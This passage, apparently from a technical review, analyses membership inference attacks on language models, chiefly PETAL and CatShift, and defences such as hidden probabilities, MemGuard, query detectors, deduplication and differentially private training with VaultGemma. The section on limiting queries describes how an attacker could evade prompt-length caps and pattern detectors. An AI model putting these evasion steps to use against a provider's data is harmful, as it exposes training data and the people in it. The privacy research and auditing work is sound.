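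This allows a rough prediction. Suppose a score follows a normal curve in each group, with a gap $g$ between the two averages and a standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group. The AUC is then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the given value. GPT-2 xl has about the same gap as Pythia, whose AUC is 0.64, so its own AUC depends on how widely its perplexities vary.

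| Spread of GPT-2 xl's perplexities, relative to Pythia's | Predicted AUC of GPT-2 xl alone |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.64 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 0.59 |
| Twice as wide | 0.57 |

These numbers are only a guide, because real perplexities are skewed, with a few very high values. But the results for the other three targets support the same conclusion. The reference attack's AUC was below 0.5 on all of them, which suggests that GPT-2 xl separates the groups even more than those models do. The surrogate alone could therefore account for much, perhaps all, of PETAL's lead over guessing on WikiMIA.

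The control takes little extra computation, because an attacker who fits separate lines has already computed the surrogate's log-probabilities. Two additions would make it more informative. The first is to rerun PETAL with a shared line. If the AUC stays at 0.64, the similarities alone are enough. The second is to combine the surrogate's score with the target's average similarity in a small classifier and check whether the similarity improves predictions on new texts.

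On MIMIR, the same ranking would also test the benchmark. Because GPT-2 xl was not trained on the Pile, its AUC should be close to 0.5 for every kind of text if the benchmark's two groups really match. There is some reason to doubt that it would be on code, where subtracting Pythia-6.9B's perplexity from GPT-2 xl's, instead of using Pythia's alone, lowers the AUC from 0.88 to 0.64. GPT-2 xl's perplexity may be low on the same files as Pythia's, or it may vary so much on code that it hides the differences in Pythia's.

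### Scoring whole datasets

The owner of a newspaper archive may care more about whether a developer trained a model on the archive than about any single article. Xiong and colleagues' CatShift tests for this, but it requires access to fine-tune the target model as well as read its output. Some companies sell fine-tuning access.

CatShift relies on the idea that fine-tuning on data the model has already seen changes its output more than fine-tuning on new data. The owner splits each text in half and fine-tunes the target to produce the second half from the first, using 600 texts. The owner then takes other texts from the archive and compares the model's continuations before and after fine-tuning. The same procedure on a set of texts known to be non-members provides a baseline. Finally, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of similarities. It finds the largest gap between their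 cumulative distributions,

$$D=\sup_x\left|F_n(x)-F_m(x)\right|$$

and converts it into a p-value, which is small if a gap of that size would rarely occur by chance.

Xiong and colleagues tested CatShift and PETAL on the 22 sources that make up the Pile, using the training portion of each as a member dataset and the validation portion as a non-member dataset. On Pythia-410M, CatShift reached an AUC of 0.979 and a TPR of 95.5% at 5% FPR. PETAL had an AUC of 0.465 and a TPR of 5.0% at the same FPR, which is no better than guessing.

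This result is hard to interpret because PETAL scores one text at a time, and Xiong and colleagues don't explain how they combined those scores into one for a dataset. If they ranked 22 member datasets against 22 non-member datasets, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so 0.465 is compatible with a modest ability to tell them apart. If they ranked single texts within each source and averaged the 22 AUCs, the result conflicts with the tests on MIMIR, whose texts also come from the Pile. In those tests, PETAL averaged 0.65 on a smaller Pythia model and 0.67 on a larger one. In that case, the difference could be due to how the two tests chose their non-members.

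In principle, PETAL should work better on whole datasets than on single texts, because averaging over many texts removes most of the random error. Suppose its AUC on single texts is only 0.52, which corresponds to a gap of 0.07 standard deviations between the mean scores of members and non-members. With 1,000 texts in each dataset, a member dataset would have a higher average score than a matching non-member dataset about 94% of the time.

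This works only if the attacker compares datasets of the same kind. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between members and non-members is only about 0.035 log units, while code and poetry can easily differ by more than one log unit. An attacker who ranked all 44 datasets by average score would mostly be sorting them by kind of text, and the AUC would be close to 0.5 even with perfect probabilities. CatShift avoids this problem by comparing every dataset with a baseline from the same source. PETAL could do this too. An owner would compare PETAL's scores for the archive with its scores for similar unpublished articles, and could apply the same statistical test as CatShift.

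CatShift's results are strong but less clear-cut than its AUC suggests. At a fixed p-value threshold of 0.1, it recognised 15 of the 22 member datasets on Pythia-410M, with no false alarms. On GPT-3.5, it gave a p-value of 0.00006 for books believed to be in the training data and 0.711 for other books, and each dataset cost about $156 to test. CatShift doesn't estimate token probabilities, so it can replace PETAL only for an owner who has many texts and wants a single answer for all of them.

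### Images and entities

*LOMIA* extends the label-only approach to models that also take images as input. It proposes three attacks, which assume that a model's output for a training sample is closer in meaning to the original and has lower perplexity. In tests on three open models and GPT-4o, the attacks outperformed adapted versions of earlier label-only attacks and were competitive with attacks that use probabilities.

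*Have You Ever Seen Them?* tests whether a model has learned about a particular person or organisation from any text. Its attacks give the model a name and some related names, prompt it in several ways to identify the named person or organisation, and check whether the answers agree. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.970 for people on OpenLLaMA-7B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. PETAL, which needs a text to score, got 0.800 for people and 0.685 for organisations.

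At 1% FPR, PETAL identified 38% of the people who were members, a far higher rate than on WikiMIA texts. But the texts about members were the openings of real Wikipedia articles, while those about non-members came from a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which was prompted to write about an invented person and a list of unrelated names. The paper warns that differences in style could help PETAL. They could also hurt it, because text written by a language model is often easy to predict, although a string of unrelated names is not. Ranking these texts by the surrogate's log-probabilities alone would show how much of the 0.800 score is due to the way they were written.

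## Defences and what they change

A provider can try to make an outsider's probability estimates less accurate by changing the interface. To ensure that even accurate estimates reveal little about the training data, the provider has to change the data itself or the training procedure.

### Making the estimates worse

| Measure | Tested against PETAL? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding probabilities | Yes | AUC within 0.01 of real perplexity's on WikiMIA, 0.02 to 0.03 lower on MIMIR |
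| Noise that leaves the top token unchanged | No | PETAL's input would stay the same |
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | AUC at most 0.03 lower |
| Cap on prompt length | No | – |
| Detecting overlapping prefixes | No | – |

Withholding the probabilities barely affects how well PETAL ranks texts, but it makes the attack more expensive. For a 128-token text, PETAL needs 127 requests and about 64 times as much input as an attacker would need if they could get the prompt's log-probabilities in a single request. The added expense matters mainly to someone checking a very large number of texts.

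A service could also return probabilities but distort them. Jia and colleagues proposed this for classifiers in *MemGuard* (2019). An attacker can train a second classifier to recognise members of the training set from the first classifier's confidence scores. MemGuard searches for a change to the scores that would mislead the second classifier, then applies it with a certain probability. The change never alters which label scores highest, so users still get the same answer.

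Suppose a language model gives "seven" a probability of 0.4 and "noon" 0.2, and MemGuard changes the reported values to 0.36 and 0.31. This misleads an attacker who relies on the reported value for "noon". But "seven" is still the top token, so PETAL compares the same two words and gets the same estimate. He et al. therefore call MemGuard ineffective against PETAL. They report no experiment, but the conclusion follows from how the two methods work.

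MemGuard may also be less effective than it first appeared against attackers who do use the scores. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports much higher attack accuracy on defended models than earlier estimates, and criticises the tests of MemGuard for ignoring attackers who adapt to the defence.

To make PETAL's estimates worse, a provider has to change the tokens it returns. Random sampling does this, but it has had little effect in tests so far. A higher temperature might have more effect, but it would also make the answers worse for ordinary users. An attacker could respond by sending each prefix several times and averaging the similarities.

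### Limiting and watching the queries

He and colleagues suggest limiting the length of prompts, because attacks do better on longer texts. They did not test a limit, and an attacker could easily get around one. With a limit of 128 tokens, the attacker would send only the last 128 tokens before each position. The model would have less context, but the attacker could still score every token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit would also cut the attacker's total input from 499,500 tokens to about 120,000.

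A much shorter cap would weaken the attack more, but PETAL reached its AUC of 0.64 on texts of only 32 words. A service that refused prompts of that length would be useless for most purposes.

A provider could instead look for the attack's unusual pattern of requests, a long series of prompts that each add one token to the last. A simple detector would store each account's recent prompts and flag any account that sends many that fit this pattern. Chat programs also resend the earlier conversation with every message, but their prompts usually grow by much more than one token. Autocomplete tools are harder to distinguish from the attack, because they may send a request after every word the user types.

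An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it by sending the prefixes in random order, mixing in prefixes from other texts or dividing them among several accounts. Putting different filler text in front of each prefix would defeat a detector that compares only how prompts begin, but it would also change the probabilities the attacker is trying to estimate.

Limits on the number of requests are harder to avoid at scale. They would hardly affect someone checking one short text, but checking 100,000 texts of 128 tokens each takes 12.7 million requests. They would restrict repeated sampling more than PETAL, because repeated sampling needs many replies per position.

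### Paraphrased texts

He and colleagues also treat paraphrasing as a possible defence. They ran the attacks on a version of WikiMIA that Zhang and colleagues had reworded, and still counted a reworded member as a member. PETAL's AUC stayed the same to two decimal places on all four models. The table gives PETAL's TPR at 1% FPR. The table also swaps He and colleagues' headings for the last two models, because the values match the original results only after the swap.

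| Model | Original texts | Paraphrased texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 2.1% | 1.8% |

On Pythia-6.9B, PETAL identified about 8 members instead of 19, while the attack using real perplexity still identified 24. Paraphrasing may hurt PETAL at strict thresholds, although a few high-scoring non-members could account for a difference this large.

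He et al. attribute the stable AUC to PETAL's use of meaning, which paraphrasing hardly changes. But the AUC of real perplexity was just as stable, and perplexity depends on the exact words. If the attacks were detecting memorised wording, rewording the texts should have weakened them. The result better fits the suspicion that attacks on WikiMIA mostly detect which events a model knows about. The same test on MIMIR, where members and non-members don't differ in date, would be more informative.

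### Removing duplicates from the training data

A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, so a developer might reduce leakage by deleting repeated copies before training. He et al. compared the original and deduplicated versions of Pythia on two parts of MIMIR, and PETAL's AUC changed by no more than 0.01, though its TPR at 1% FPR changed more.

| Size of Pythia | GitHub: original | GitHub: deduplicated | Hacker News: original | Hacker News: deduplicated |
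|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 26.4% | 30.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 1.4B | 31.2% | 40.4% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 2.8B | 33.6% | 38.0% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 6.9B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

He et al. write that deduplication does not affect this metric "at all", which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 9.2 points. But the rate rose in five cases and fell in three, so there is no sign that deduplication protected the members.

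This doesn't show that deduplication is useless, because it can help only texts that had duplicates, and He and colleagues did not separate those from the rest. If most of the members appeared only once in the Pile, deduplication changed almost nothing for them. A fairer test would compare the two versions of Pythia on texts that originally appeared ten or more times.

### Why differential privacy limits every attack

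Differential privacy limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the trained model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, gives the standard definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

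A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee also covers anything an attacker computes from the model without using the training data again. This includes PETAL's queries, similarities and estimates, provided the surrogate did not train on the same private data.

Now let $S$ be the set of models for which an attack flags a certain text as a member. If $D$ contains the text and $D'$ doesn't, the probability on the left is the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

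$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

This formula does not depend on the attacker's skill, so the limit holds even for an attacker who knows every probability exactly. Swapping $D$ and $D'$ gives a second inequality. If $\delta$ is negligible, the two inequalities together imply that the AUC is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
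|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.998 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 2 would still allow PETAL's results on WikiMIA, an AUC of 0.64 and a TPR of 4.9%. Real attacks will probably fall well short of the limit set by $\varepsilon$, because that limit has to hold for the most exposed text and the best possible attack.

The limit applies only if members and non-members are otherwise alike. On WikiMIA, an attack could exceed it without breaking the guarantee, because a private model can still learn from thousands of articles what happened in 2015.

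### VaultGemma

When He and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no publicly available language model pre-trained with differential privacy. Google released one, VaultGemma, in September 2025. It has one billion parameters and was trained on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). No larger successor seems to have followed, and Google DeepMind's VaultGemma page still described the one-billion-parameter model in July 2026.

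At each training step, the program calculates how each sequence of text would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. This keeps the influence of any one sequence small compared with the noise. VaultGemma's guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.0 and a $\delta$ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a long document may be spread over several of them. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a text that appears in two sequences, the effective $\varepsilon$ doubles to 4, which allows a TPR of 54.6% at 1% FPR. For a text in three sequences, $\varepsilon$ is 6 and the limit is practically meaningless. A widely republished article gets much less protection than a private letter that appears once, and the $\varepsilon=2$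 guarantee does not cover a person mentioned in many documents.

Private training also made the model worse. The first three rows below are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues. The last row is from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the models wrote encyclopedia articles, and another language model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

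| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Gemma 3 is newer, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture and has about twice as many parameters, also got 50.3% of its claims right. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma on the science articles, even though it dates from 2019 and all the articles were written after 2020.

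Differential privacy may also make PETAL's estimates less accurate. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, private training spread the probability over more tokens. The top token is then less probable, so closeness to it is weaker evidence of the true token's probability. A line fitted on an ordinary surrogate would probably also overestimate the probability of exact matches.

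### Tests of VaultGemma

Sinha and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text, while every non-private Gemma model they compared had memorised some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 sequences of 100 tokens that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per sequence, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. These results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which gives little protection to text that occurs so often.

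Both groups tested extraction, which is harder than membership inference because the model has to reproduce the text. A model could reproduce none of its training texts and still give them slightly higher probabilities. There appears to be no published membership inference test of VaultGemma, using PETAL or any other attack. Anyone can download the model and read its real probabilities, but Google has not released the training data, so outsiders have no reliable lists of texts that were in it and matching texts that were not. Google could run the test itself, or researchers could train a small model on the Pile with differential privacy and test it with MIMIR.

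### What hiding probabilities costs users and auditors

Developers use log-probabilities to identify uncertain answers and to choose among candidate answers. Without log-probabilities, they have to sample repeatedly or prompt the model for a confidence rating, which is slower or less reliable.

Auditors with only the text output lose accuracy as well as time. The 2025 paper *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* describes membership inference as the main tool for measuring how much a model leaks in practice, usually by the TPR at a low FPR. It links this measure to European data protection law and to guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner. On arXiv papers, PETAL detects fewer members than real perplexity does, so an auditor relying on it would underestimate the leak.

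Auditors can also use an attack to check a claim of differential privacy. If $\delta$ is negligible, the limit above means $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log(\mathrm{TPR}/\mathrm{FPR})$. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of audit with canaries, artificial texts that the auditor plants in the training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained without differential privacy, their canaries gave a TPR of 49.6% at 1% FPR, compared with 4.2% for earlier designs. Ignoring sampling error, those rates imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.9 with their canaries but only 1.4 with the earlier ones, so a weaker attack makes the same model look more private.

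Planting canaries requires the developer's cooperation before training. According to a note on a personal site, *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, the strongest formal audits generally need such cooperation, so an outsider can't run them on a finished model. Cebere, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, propose an audit that uses only a finished model's outputs and texts known from an independent source to be in or out of its training data. They point out that providers currently control much of the evidence for their own privacy claims.

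Hiding probabilities is therefore a poor defence against membership inference. Providers have a better reason to hide them if they want to stop competitors from copying the model. They could still give approved auditors the log-probabilities of texts the auditors submit, but they would then decide who gets to check their claims.
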